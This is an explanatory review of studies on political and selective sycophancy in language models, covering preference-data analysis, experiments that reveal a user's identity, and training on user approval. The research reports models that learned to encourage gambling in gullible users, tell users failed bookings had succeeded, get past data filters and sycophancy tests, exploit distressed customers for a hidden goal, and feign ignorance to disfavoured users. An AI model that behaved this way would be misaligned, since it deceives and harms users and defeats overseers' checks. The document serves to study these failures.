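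The two groups largely agreed on the direction of the slant but not on its size. The models would have looked more partisan if only Republicans had rated the answers, so a developer who relied only on Democrats might have missed part of the problem. However, these ratings don't measure approval, since a person can notice a slant and like it.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay about a later round of the study, Hall also describes how people rated the answers' quality. Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers higher than Democrats did, and the reverse was true of Democratic-slanted answers. But Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant. If this holds generally, taking sides on such questions doesn't raise a model's ratings, however well it can guess a rater's party.

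Stray and colleagues, by contrast, found that people rated an answer that argued their own side slightly above a balanced one. Differences in method may explain the conflict. Stray and colleagues had models argue for one side, while Hall's team classified ordinary answers by how slanted people thought they were. People who find an answer poor for another reason may also be quicker to call it biased, which would make slanted answers look worse than they are. Stray and colleagues also grouped people by their position on each issue rather than by party, and a party contains people on both sides of many issues. Whether taking sides raises an answer's rating may therefore depend on the issue and on how openly partisan the answer is.

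Harrison also notes, and Hall acknowledges, that what people see as neutral may not be accurate. An answer about a settled fact may seem slanted to people who reject the fact. A model that softened the answer to please them would be ingratiating itself, even if its slant score improved.

### A regression for unequal incentives

With the right data, one could extend the 2023 regression to measure each faction's reward for agreement. Suppose there are two factions, and let P be the probability that a rater picks answer 1 over answer 2:

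ln(P / (1 − P)) = k + bq + gs + ht + u

- q is how much better answer 1 is than answer 2, according to a measure that doesn't depend on these raters, such as a fact-check.
- s is how much more answer 1 agrees with the position of the rater's own faction.
- t is how much more answer 1 agrees with the other faction's position.
- k is the faction term, a group's general tendency to pick answer 1. It should be close to zero if the answers appear in random order.
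- u is a random effect for the rater, meaning this person's own departure from the group's tendency.

The analyst estimates k, b, g and h separately for each faction. Here g is the faction's reward for agreement with its own position, and h is its reward or penalty for agreement with its rivals. The analyst can separate the two only if some answers support one side without rejecting the other. If every answer that agrees with conservatives contradicts liberals by the same amount, s and t are exact opposites, and the analyst can't tell from the data which one raters care about.

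Individual raters will also differ in how much they enjoy agreement, which u doesn't capture, so the model should let g vary by rater too. Otherwise, 500 ratings from one rater who especially enjoys agreement could look like strong evidence about the whole faction.

Suppose the estimates are b = 1 for both factions and g = 0.8 for faction A but 0.3 for faction B. If two answers are equally good and one agrees more with the rater's side by one unit, A's raters pick it 69% of the time and B's raters 57%. A's raters would still pick the more agreeable answer half the time if it were 0.8 units worse, and B's raters if it were 0.3 units worse. If a reward model could identify the factions perfectly from the prompts, it would learn score differences of 0.8 and 0.3. In the idealised version of RLHF described earlier, with an optimisation strength of 5 and even starting odds, the trained model would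 give the more agreeable answer to A 98% of the time and to B 82% of the time.

Factions can also differ in g because one faction's raters are less careful. More random choices shrink all of a faction's coefficients. If faction A has b = 1 and g = 0.8, and faction B has b = 0.5 and g = 0.4, both would give up the same amount of quality for agreement. The analyst should compare the ratio g/b as well as g itself.

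The choice of grader matters too. Hall's essay reports that AI models' judgments of political slant often differ from people's, and the graders in Meta's audit frequently disagreed about which answer was more agreeable. Random mistakes in s usually push g towards zero, but a grader that recognises liberal positions more reliably than conservative ones could make liberals appear to reward agreement more than conservatives do, even if they don't. Having members of both factions code a sample of the answers would help detect this.

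Unequal coefficients would show that the data offer an unequal incentive, but not that a model responds to it. The prompts may contain no usable cue, the reward model may fail to learn the pattern, or another part of training, such as a penalty for false statements, may outweigh it. Equal coefficients wouldn't rule out favouritism. In the earlier 60/40 example, both factions valued agreement equally, but siding only with the larger one earned more reward because the cue was imperfect. Predicting what training rewards therefore also requires knowing the factions' sizes and how well prompts reveal a rater's faction.

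### Why the number of raters limits precision

A rater's choices tend to resemble one another, so a second choice from the same person adds less information than a choice from someone new. If there are n comparisons in total, each rater makes m of them, and the correlation between one rater's choices is ρ, the data are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent comparisons. For 5,000 comparisons from 100 raters, m is 50. With a correlation of 0.1, the denominator is 5.9 and the data are worth about 850 independent comparisons. The margin of error for a choice that raters make half the time is then about 3.4 percentage points, rather than the 1.4 points that 5,000 independent comparisons would give.

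Asking the same 100 people for another 5,000 comparisons would raise the effective sample size only to about 920, and more comparisons from them could never raise it above 1,000. Spreading the original 5,000 comparisons over 200 people would raise it to about 1,470. If the original 100 people split evenly into two factions, the margin of error for the difference between the factions is about 6.7 points, so the study could easily miss a real difference of 5 points.

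The same formula gives a rough idea of how much the public datasets could reveal. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.1 and an equal number of comparisons from each rater. Raters actually contributed unequal numbers, which makes the data less informative.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Approximate independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 | 115 | 1,140 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 10,000 |
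| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 31,600 |

HH-RLHF has over six times as many comparisons as PRISM but would be much less useful for studying differences between people. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the actual correlation will vary with the question. It may be close to zero for spelling mistakes and much higher for abortion.

Even Community Alignment is small once its raters are divided into factions. About 17% of its 672 American raters, or 113 people, described themselves as right-leaning. If they each made the average number of comparisons, their choices would carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones, and many of the comparisons have nothing to do with politics.

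### What a dataset must record, and the cost to privacy

To estimate the regression and check its assumptions, a dataset needs at least the following:

- a stable code for each rater, so that an analyst can group that person's choices;
- the rater's relevant affiliations and positions, collected before the rating begins, because seeing the answers might influence what people report;
- the exact instructions, including whether the rater should judge as a user, an expert or a member of the public;
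- the full conversation, who wrote the prompt, and any profile or other cue that the model received;
- every answer on offer, the order in which they appeared, and the model and settings that produced them;
- the choice or score, including ties and skipped questions;
- separate judgments of each answer's accuracy and of whose position it supports.

Some prompts must also go to raters from every faction, with the same answers, as in a crossed panel.

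Such records are sensitive because a person's religion, politics and country, combined with a conversation about a divorce or an illness, may be enough to identify them even without a name. Kirk and colleagues replaced participants' identities with codes, checked the conversations for personal information and prohibited users of the dataset from trying to identify anyone, but they acknowledge that risks remain. Zhang and colleagues told raters not to include names, addresses or similar details. Even with these precautions, someone could still be recognised from a distinctive story they told.

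Raters can protect themselves by not answering questions about their politics, but this weakens the analysis. About 8% of Community Alignment's American raters preferred not to state their politics, and another 18% said they didn't think of themselves in those terms. In Italy, these two groups made up almost half of the raters. If people who distrust AI companies are also less willing to reveal their politics, the members of a faction who do answer may not represent it.

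A developer could reduce the risk by keeping affiliations in a separate file, using broad categories and publishing only the regression's results, but this would make it harder for outside researchers to check for favouritism. Detailed profiles can also be used to tailor models to raters. *PRISM-X* (2026), for example, draws on PRISM to study how to fine-tune models to individual preferences. A developer could likewise take the records an auditor uses to measure how much a faction favours agreement, and train a model to agree with that faction.

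## Experiments that tell a model who is asking or judging

Even if preference data reward agreement with some groups more than others, a model may not learn to treat the groups differently. Researchers can check by repeating a question and changing only the information the model gets about the person who is asking or judging. If the answers change, the model is sensitive to that information, but this would suggest that it favors some groups only if the effect differs between groups.

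### Nine political identities

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used 450 policy dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. Each came with a short invented news item that gave both sides something to cite. In one, a city raised its minimum wage, after which low-wage workers earned 20% more per hour but 12% of small businesses moved to neighbouring areas. The researchers asked 13 models for an opinion on each item under four conditions, in which the model was told the user's political identity, the user's opinion, both or neither.

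The identities came from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation that sorted Americans into nine political groups in 2021, from the Progressive Left to Faith and Flag Conservatives. The model saw a paragraph describing the user's group. The opinions were first-person arguments for one side of the dilemma. When the model received only an opinion, the text contained no deliberate clue to the writer's identity.

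Three AI judges then scored how far each answer leaned, from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). They saw the news item and the answer but not the information about the user. The researchers averaged the three scores and calculated

shift = score with the information − score without it

If a model's answer scores −2 when it knows nothing about the user and +4 when it is told the user is conservative, the shift is +6. Measuring shifts removes any constant error, such as a judge's tendency to place every answer one point too far left.

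The three AI judges agreed closely about the answers to anonymous users, with rank correlations of at least 0.91, but less closely about the shifts. Agreement was lowest when the model had received both an identity and an opinion, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.76. Three people also rated 100 answers from this condition. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.626 with the AI averages, so the two sets shared about 39% of their variation. Averages over hundreds of answers are more reliable than individual scores, but averaging doesn't remove an error that all three AI judges share, such as reading any mention of small businesses as conservative.

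All 13 models shifted towards the position that the identity implied. The size of the shift varied greatly, and models that responded strongly to identities tended to respond weakly to opinions. The table shows the gap between the rightward and leftward shifts for three models.

| Model | Gap produced by identities | Gap produced by opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
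| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

The negative number means that Kimi moved against the user's opinion, leaning left when the user argued for the right and vice versa. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between the two gaps was −0.76, where −1 would mean one ranking was the exact reverse of the other. Thirteen models are too few to estimate this correlation precisely, but as Fu and colleagues point out, a test that used only stated opinions would make Kimi look fairly resistant to sycophancy.

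The two kinds of information also appeared in different places. The identity was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, and the opinion was in the user's message. In a small 30-item check, the researchers moved the identity to the user's message for one model and the opinion to the system prompt for another. Both effects remained significant, so placement can't be the whole explanation.

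The identity paragraphs described each group as well as naming it. The one for Faith and Flag Conservatives stated that 75% of them favour military strength over diplomacy, and diplomacy was one of the five subjects. On some dilemmas, a model could therefore get the group's opinion directly from the prompt instead of inferring it from a stereotype. The system prompt also described the task as analysis for a user with this background, which a model could reasonably interpret as a request to tailor its answers to the user.

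Telling a model both the user's identity and the user's opinion moved its answers about as far as the stronger of the two did alone. When the two conflicted, the identity sometimes had the larger effect. When a user identified as a Committed Conservative argued for a left-leaning position, answers from Kimi and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b moved 6.9 and 6.8 points to the right. That shift seems unlikely to please someone who has just argued the opposite, which suggests that these models were following the group's usual politics instead of inferring what this user wanted to hear.

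However, the conflicting opinions may not always have been convincing. GPT-4.1 wrote them in the voice of each group, and one published example, which was supposed to give a left-wing user's argument for the conservative side on parental leave, ends by calling for paid leave as a right. If the opinions that Fu and colleagues gave to conservatives also drifted back towards that group's usual views, some of the apparent conflicts were not real.

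When the model was told only the user's identity, its answers were slanted in a less obvious way. The judges found that 9% of answers to anonymous users left out one side's facts, compared with 20% when the model was told the user's identity and 28% when it was told the user's opinion. The share of answers that treated one position as the only defensible one was 18%, 30% and 38% in the same three conditions. Users who mention only who they are might therefore receive an answer that leans their way but still looks fairly balanced.

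### Whether one side receives more

In six of the 13 models, answers moved 1.2 to 4.0 points less for Faith and Flag Conservatives, the group furthest to the right, than for Committed Conservatives, the next group along. If the models simply matched each group's politics, their answers should lean furthest right for Faith and Flag Conservatives. Fu and colleagues read some of the answers and found that they had become more detached, describing the text as aimed at the group instead of speaking from the group's point of view.

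This is a real difference between neighbouring factions, but its cause is unclear. The group's profile mentions evangelical religion, reliance on Fox News and reluctance to take COVID-19 vaccines, and any of these could have changed how a model read the task. The other seven models didn't show the drop, so models don't generally concede less to the far right.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found a much larger difference between left and right. They gave six models the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most. When the question didn't describe the person asking, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. When it began "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view", the share rose to 85–93%. When a conservative Republican asked, it fell to 14–43%.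 On the response scale, the models' answers moved eight times as far for the conservative as for the progressive.

Much of this asymmetry may come from the starting point. A model that is closer to Democrats on about 74% of questions can move at most 26 points further left, but 74 points to the right. Taking the middle of each reported range, the models moved about half of the possible distance for the progressive and about 60% for the conservative. The larger shift for conservatives therefore does not mean that the models had a much stronger tendency to agree with them.

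The further left a model leaned by default, the further right it tended to move when a conservative asked, with a correlation of 0.80. Törnberg and Schimmel take this as a sign that models accommodate the person asking instead of holding fixed views. But if every model ends up in roughly the same place when a conservative asks, those that started further left must move further, whatever the reason. The correlation is also weak evidence because it comes from only six models.

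The researchers tested who models imagine is asking when the prompt doesn't say. They chose 30 questions and had the models name the answer that the asker would want to hear. The models chose the option favoured by Democrats 75% of the time for an undescribed asker, 87% for the progressive and 19% for the conservative. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the likely asker mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. Introducing the asker as an academic auditor changed the answers very little.

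A model's default slant may therefore be partly tailored to an imagined evaluator, which makes it harder to distinguish a fixed slant from a response to cues. The researchers also introduced the asker as someone from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, or from the Center for American Progress, a liberal one. People from these institutes resemble rival evaluators more closely than ordinary users with political views do, and introducing the asker this way produced the same asymmetry, though a smaller one.

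Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, found the opposite asymmetry. They registered their predictions in advance and tested ten models on ten political topics, using questions from national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia. In one part of the study, each question came after one of 2,700 short biographies, which combined different political ideologies, races, genders, ages and levels of education. Eight of the ten models gave enough usable answers for this part.

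Answers were on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher numbers for the side that liberal users moved the models towards. The table shows how far each model's answers moved from those it gave to an otherwise similar but politically neutral user.

| Model | Liberal user | Conservative user |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.90 | −0.57 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | +0.87 | −0.60 |
| Mistral Large | +0.71 | −0.26 |
| Command A | +0.59 | −0.24 |
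| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.52 | −0.63 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.51 | −0.17 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +0.51 | −0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.46 | −0.16 |

Six of the eight models shifted further for liberals than for conservatives. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 shifted the least overall but the most unevenly, with shifts about three times as large for liberals.

The two studies used different models and questions, but their different reference points may explain much of the conflict between their results. Törnberg and Schimmel compared each answer with the model's answer to an undescribed person, which already leaned left. The table compares it with the answer to someone who claimed to be neutral. If the model gives more centrist answers to a neutral user, it has more room to move left for a liberal. Anyone testing for favouritism would need both reference points, because the choice of a single one could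 determine which side looks favoured.

A model can also treat groups differently by declining to answer. Even after repeated attempts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of the prompts with biographies, and it failed to answer more often when the user appeared conservative. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues therefore left it out of the comparison. Averaging only the answers a model gives would hide this difference.

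### Cues in the wording of a question

Raters seldom state their politics, so a model in training would usually have to rely on weaker cues. Demographic facts seem to help little. In the biography experiment, stated ideology accounted for 10–37% of the variation in a model's answers that the other factors left unexplained, while race, gender, age and education each accounted for less than 2%.

Wording may be a stronger cue. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Every model moved towards the side that uses the term, by an average of 0.74 points on the five-point scale. Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven models with publicly available weights, and in 4.2% for the three closed models.

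A reward model could use such wording as a cue about the person asking, but loaded terms also change the question. One pair of questions asked whether Britain should provide military aid in response to Russia's actions, described as an "unprovoked invasion" in one version and a "special military operation" in the other. Only the first description includes the claim that Russia attacked without cause. A model might support aid more strongly because of that claim without drawing any conclusion about the user.

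The problem is worse in another part of the study, where the questions contained different premises and the average effect was 1.14 points. One statement was that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and its counterpart was that immigration lowers wages. Someone could consistently agree with both, so the researchers describe the multiple-choice result as a difference in agreement with two sets of statements, not a change in one fixed policy view.

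### Choosing a side for the judge

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) described the judge to the models, rather than the person asking. They were studying debate, a proposed way to supervise very capable AI systems. In a debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which side has the better case. The four debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

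The researchers first found out what each model would say when no judge was involved. They asked each model 300 moral and opinion questions, five times each, and took its most common answer as its prior view. They then reworded the questions and discarded any that at least one model answered inconsistently, leaving 145. One of these was whether a student should look up answers online during an exam.

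For each question, they wrote a description of a judge who would probably disagree with the model. When a model put duty above retribution, for example, it faced a vindictive judge who was inclined towards vigilante justice. In the prompt, they told the model its goal was to convince the judge and win, and asked which side it wanted to defend. As a control, the model also chose a side without any description of the judge.

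All four models abandoned their prior view much more often when they were given a description of the judge's character. The researchers used McNemar's test, which considers only the cases where a model switched sides in one condition but not the other. If the description made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur less than 1 time in 10,000. Claude and Gemini switched more often as lone advisers, while the two OpenAI models switched more often against an opponent.

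A debater instructed to win is doing its job when it picks the judge's side. Lawyers also choose arguments with the judge in mind, and people don't take their closing speeches as their private opinions. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions created a tension between winning and staying faithful to a prior view. Because a legitimate instruction warrants the change of sides, the experiment doesn't meet the definition of selective ingratiation.

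The result still matters for supervision, because a lone adviser that adopts the judge's view argues only for what the judge already believes. The judge can ask questions, but no one is assigned to argue the other side. In a debate, the opponent has to take the side the first model didn't choose, so the judge hears both cases.

The experiment also didn't test whether switching wins approval. The judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to be objective and did not play the character in the description. Models were more persuasive to this judge when they defended their prior view. This may be partly because Claude 3.5 Haiku already shared many of those views, since it chose the same side in about 85% of the debates on a given question.

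Carro and colleagues also didn't compare one group of judges with another. Every judge they described disagreed with the model, so the results don't show whether a model would give way more readily to a vindictive judge than to a forgiving one. A closer test would describe judges with opposite characters and ask the model for honest advice instead of a winning argument. If the advice still changed to suit the judge, an instruction to persuade couldn't be the reason.

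### When agreement is wrong or harms someone else

A political answer can change without becoming false, so it is hard to judge whether a concession was justified. Factual questions avoid this difficulty. In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) asked four models to settle bets between a user and a friend on questions such as how many ribs humans have. If the model wrongly declares the user the winner, the friend loses a bet they should have won.

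The researchers used 100 questions. They made the user right half the time, varied whose answer came first and repeated each prompt 50 times. An impartial model's mistakes should favour the user and the friend equally. The table averages the results over the two orders.

| Model | User was right but did not win | User was wrong but won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 17.2% | 3.4% |
| Mistral Large | 15.4% | 6.0% |
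| GPT-4o | 15.2% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6.0% | 18.2% |

When the user had a bet with a friend, GPT-4o and Gemini favoured the user, while Claude and Mistral favoured the friend. In another test, without a bet, the user asked either "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?", and Claude and Mistral were no longer biased against the user. Ben Natan and Tsur speculate, without testing it, that human raters had rewarded fairness during training, and that these two models overcompensated when agreeing with the user would hurt someone else.

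The order of the answers also mattered. Gemini wrongly declared the user the winner 12.5% of the time when the user's answer came first and 23.9% when it came last. A test that always put the user's answer last would have made the model look more sycophantic than it was.

The paper's significance tests also overstate how certain the differences between models are. The researchers used the setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible, then treated all 20,000 responses from each model as independent. Fifty nearly identical responses to one prompt provide little more information than one, so the effective sample is closer to 100 questions than to 20,000 independent trials.

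In the bet experiment, a concession to one person comes at another's expense, which isn't the case in the political experiments. But the user and the friend aren't factions, and the friend never evaluates the model. Claude's tilt towards the friend is also hard to explain if it was trying to please the user, who is the only person in the conversation.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who also audited preference data, examined unwarranted agreement on a larger scale. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each designed to make a model agree with a claim that was false, contested or impossible to verify. Fourteen models replied to the messages, which came with no background information, with a one-paragraph profile of the user, with someone else's profile, or after various long conversations.

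The matching profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The mismatched profile made little difference, so the mere presence of a profile can't explain the increase. Across models, the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

The profile had less effect when a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding separated it from the message. Inappropriate agreement was then only 2.42 points higher than with no background. Even without a profile, conversations that revealed something about a user's life raised inappropriate agreement by 1.70 to 2.55 points, including when the conversation came from a different user. Some of the increase may therefore come from a more personal setting rather than from knowing this user's views.

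The 6.97-point figure is an average over all the invented users, so it doesn't show whether some groups received larger concessions than others. A model could make large concessions to religious users and almost none to secular ones and still produce the same average.

One comparison does suggest unequal treatment. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, but with only 14.0% of those from users who seemed open to it. Raters in the preference data also favoured agreement more strongly when the user sounded defensive. However, the two groups' messages were different, so the claims may have differed as well as the tone. A faction whose members often sound closed to disagreement could receive more unwarranted agreement than others, although people who resist correction aren't a faction in themselves.

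### Other explanations for the same behaviour

These experiments are good evidence that models respond to cues about the people they deal with, but much weaker evidence that training on approval caused the response. All of them tested finished models, which could also have learned from human writing to match an audience. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues say that finding the cause would require comparing successive versions of the same model during training, or matched versions with and without the later training stages.

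The experiments also can't establish that a model seeks approval. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models can name the answer a person would like, but a model may predict this without using the prediction to choose its own answer. Some other results, such as Kimi's movement against stated opinions, fit poorly with a wish to please the user. Testing for such a wish requires changing a model's beliefs about its judge, as Højmark and colleagues did.

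Even the effect on approval is uncertain, because none of these studies asked members of the groups to rate the answers tailored to them. A conservative might not like an answer that has moved nine points to the right, since the surveys by Stray, Hall and their colleagues found that people had little or no preference for answers from their own side over balanced ones. If tailoring goes further than a group wants, it could lower approval, and training on that group's ratings should then discourage it.

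## Experiments that train a model on conflicting evaluators

Training experiments can show whether rewarding approval makes a model tailor its answers, because researchers choose the raters and control what the model can learn about them. No published experiment appears to have used rival political or professional factions as raters. The closest experiments rewarded a model for pleasing users who wanted different things, trained a model to favour people who shared its tastes, or changed what a model believed its judges wanted.

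### Rewarding a model for pleasing its users

The earliest of these experiments came from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, who trained small chat models on the approval of invented users. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training. Each round had four steps:

1. The model replied to users whom another model had invented. Some of these users came with a short biography.
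2. A model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as having received a thumbs up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as having received a thumbs down.
4. An algorithm, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely.

The updated model then talked to new users. The algorithm suits this feedback because it learns from single replies marked good or bad, whereas standard RLHF needs a choice between two replies to the same prompt.

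The conversations were of four kinds. In the first, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as returning to gambling. In the second, they asked for a booking, which the model attempted with a tool that always failed. In the third, they were undecided about doing something risky, such as trying cigarettes. In the fourth, they asked political questions from a liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right point of view.

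When every user's feedback rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged addiction and theft, told people that failed bookings had gone through, and agreed with extreme political opinions. The political result is an example of even-handed tailoring, because all four camps rewarded agreement and the model had no reason to prefer one of them.

In a further experiment using the conversations about harmful habits, the researchers mixed "gameable" users, who rewarded encouragement, with users who rewarded sound advice. The gameable users' biographies implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users' biographies implied independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them and to behave appropriately with everybody else. It also gave different advice to two versions of the same person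 that differed only in character traits.

This behaviour meets the four conditions for selective ingratiation. The answer changed with the person judging it, the change won approval, nothing in the task warranted it, and the model did not do the same for other users. But the gameable users are only loosely a faction. They agreed on which answers deserved a high rating because the researchers had programmed them to, and they were not in conflict with the other users. The changed answers also harmed the users they pleased rather than a rival group.

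The selection step may have made it easier for the model to learn from such a small group. Only 6.25% of conversations became positive examples, so 2% of users could supply almost a third of those examples if they gave the highest ratings. A real thumbs-up button could have a similar effect if some groups press it much more readily than others.

Targeting a small group also makes the behaviour hard to find. Suppose a model misbehaves with every member of the 2% and with nobody else. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain two bad ones on average, but 13% of such samples would contain none. Someone who found one or two might reasonably take them for isolated mistakes.

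### How little a cue has to reveal

Describing a user as gullible in a biography comes close to telling the model whom to exploit, so Williams and colleagues tried other ways of distinguishing the two groups. In each case, they made half of the users gameable.

| Difference between the groups | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Fairly clear differences in how users described their problem | It learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the biographies |
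| Differences that were hard to notice | It struggled to tell the groups apart from one message but had no trouble with two |
| Favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others | It learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the biographies |
| No difference at the start of the conversation | It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others |

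In the last version, the model could identify gameable users only from what they wrote during the conversation, so it often made mistakes. Williams and colleagues expect the error rates to depend on how many users are gameable, which fits the reward threshold calculated earlier. They also suggest that colour worked better than gullibility because a model with safety training may be especially careful with someone it has been told is gullible, and so take longer to learn that encouraging this person earns reward.

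The colour result is the most troubling for anyone looking for favouritism. Liking red has nothing to do with wanting encouragement to gamble, but the model could use this preference because it reliably predicted the reward. If conservative and liberal raters differed in their spelling or in how they greeted a chatbot, a model could in principle use that difference to tell them apart without any mention of politics. An auditor who varied only the user's stated party might then miss the favouritism.

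### What standard tests and safeguards missed

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test measures whether the model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. The other measures whether the model praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to have written it or to like it. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. When 2% of users in the conversations about harmful habits were gameable, the trained model's scores didn't differ from the original's.

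The tests probably missed the problem because they contained none of the biographies that trigger the behaviour. They also measured accuracy on quiz questions, which is different from what the model had learned, since a model can answer those questions correctly and still tell a gambler to keep gambling.

The researchers then tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing ordinary safety data into the training. This did little to reduce harmful replies, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved scores on the public tests, so a developer relying on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

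Filtering the training data worked better, but not reliably. Before training, a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed those it judged harmful. The researchers tried filtering with a general instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried training on the rejected conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every setting.

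In the conversations about harmful habits and politics, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful replies, but the model still learned to misbehave from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filter's input included the tool's error message, and its instructions described hiding such errors as deception, but it still let many of these replies through.

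The booking result illustrates the earlier concern that penalising obvious flattery can encourage subtler kinds. If a filter removed every answer that openly agreed with a favoured faction, a model might learn to leave out facts the faction dislikes. The result doesn't show that this would happen with political answers, but it is a reason to check for subtler concessions after introducing a filter.

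Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes after misreading what the user had said. The training had not used written reasoning, so it had not directly rewarded these excuses. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports something similar in a newer model, which learned to break a rule mainly when a cue was present and usually reasoned that the rule didn't apply. Because a model's reasoning can sound kind, someone who checks it for an admission that the model wants to please someone may miss the behaviour.

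### Newer models and a hidden goal

The user-feedback study is limited because no real person rated anything, the booking tool failed every time, and the models were small even for 2024. However, the researchers found the same growth in harmful behaviour in three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They also argue that, given the 2% result, the simulation needs to be realistic for only a small minority of users.

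More recent models can respond to a user's weaknesses without any such training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then secretly instructed it to promote the other. One airline customer, for example, had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Fourteen models followed the hidden goal, and 12 of them used a customer's distress or lack of money as a reason to accept the promoted option.

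To separate targeting from ordinary salesmanship, the researchers compared customers who differed by one sentence, such as whether money was extremely tight or not an issue. They calculated

targeting = (increase for vulnerable customers) − (increase for matched customers)

where each increase is how much more often the model exploited the customer's situation once it had the goal. Among the nine open models, the figure was 10.4 percentage points for financial strain and 6.7 for distress. Models exploited a lack of knowledge 3.4 points less than its opposite, and having nobody to ask made no clear difference. GPT-6.1 Sol was the one model that largely ignored the goal, promoting it in at most 2.1% of replies.

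These models were following an instruction from the company, so the experiment isn't evidence that they sought the customer's approval. It does suggest that the ability to use such cues is common in current models. Training that rewarded targeting would therefore strengthen an ability that most of them already have.

### Why paid raters are harder to target

Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate its reply. It can still learn to exploit weaknesses that annotators share, such as not checking a long calculation, but it can't single out an individual annotator.

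They mention an important exception, which is that annotators who talk to the model themselves, as some did for Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, reveal information about who they are, much as ordinary users do.

Even when strangers rate answers to a fixed list of prompts, a topic may attract raters from one group. If nurses rated most of the medical answers and programmers rated most of the answers about code, the subject alone would be a cue to the rater's group.

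### Teaching a model to favour like-minded users

In the user-feedback study, the model benefited from treating people differently. A small project in a research mentoring programme in autumn 2025 tested whether a model could learn favouritism as a general habit. The researchers used standing instructions to make Qwen3-14B favour a particular fruit, for example by giving it an unwavering preference for limes. The user then expressed the same preference or said they disliked that fruit before asking about something unrelated.

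The model learned from example answers rather than from rewards. In the first experiment, it was trained on about 4,000 examples in which it agreed with users who shared its taste and contradicted those who didn't. The questions were about politics and research on language technology. After training, the model did the same on new questions of the same kind.

The researchers then tested the trained model on philosophy questions, replacing its taste in fruit with a taste in film genres. The habit it had learned for fruit did not extend to films. Across three runs, its rate of agreement did not differ significantly from the original model's, whether or not the user shared its taste.

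When the examples contained three disagreements for every agreement, the model instead became more contrarian with everybody and did not learn to distinguish the groups. Agreement fell from 83.5% to 69.0% with users who shared the model's taste, and from 72.0% to 67.0% with users who didn't. The starting figures differed by 11.5 points, but with only 100 questions in each condition, it is hard to know how much of that gap is real.

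In the second experiment, the researchers trained the model to withhold help from users who disliked the fruit it liked. About 6,000 examples showed it helping users who shared its taste or mentioned something irrelevant, and as many showed it refusing or hedging with users who disliked its fruit. The researchers then replaced fruit with political parties. When the instructions described the model as a supporter of the Democrats and the user as a Republican, the model claimed not to know the smallest prime number ending in 5, although 5 was among the four options and the model had identified it as prime in its reasoning.

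This transfer to politics was weak. It appeared when the instructions named the user's party but not when they only mentioned things associated with Republicans. The researchers judged it by reading examples instead of counting how often it happened. At most, the project shows that favouritism learned on a trivial subject can sometimes carry over to a political one.

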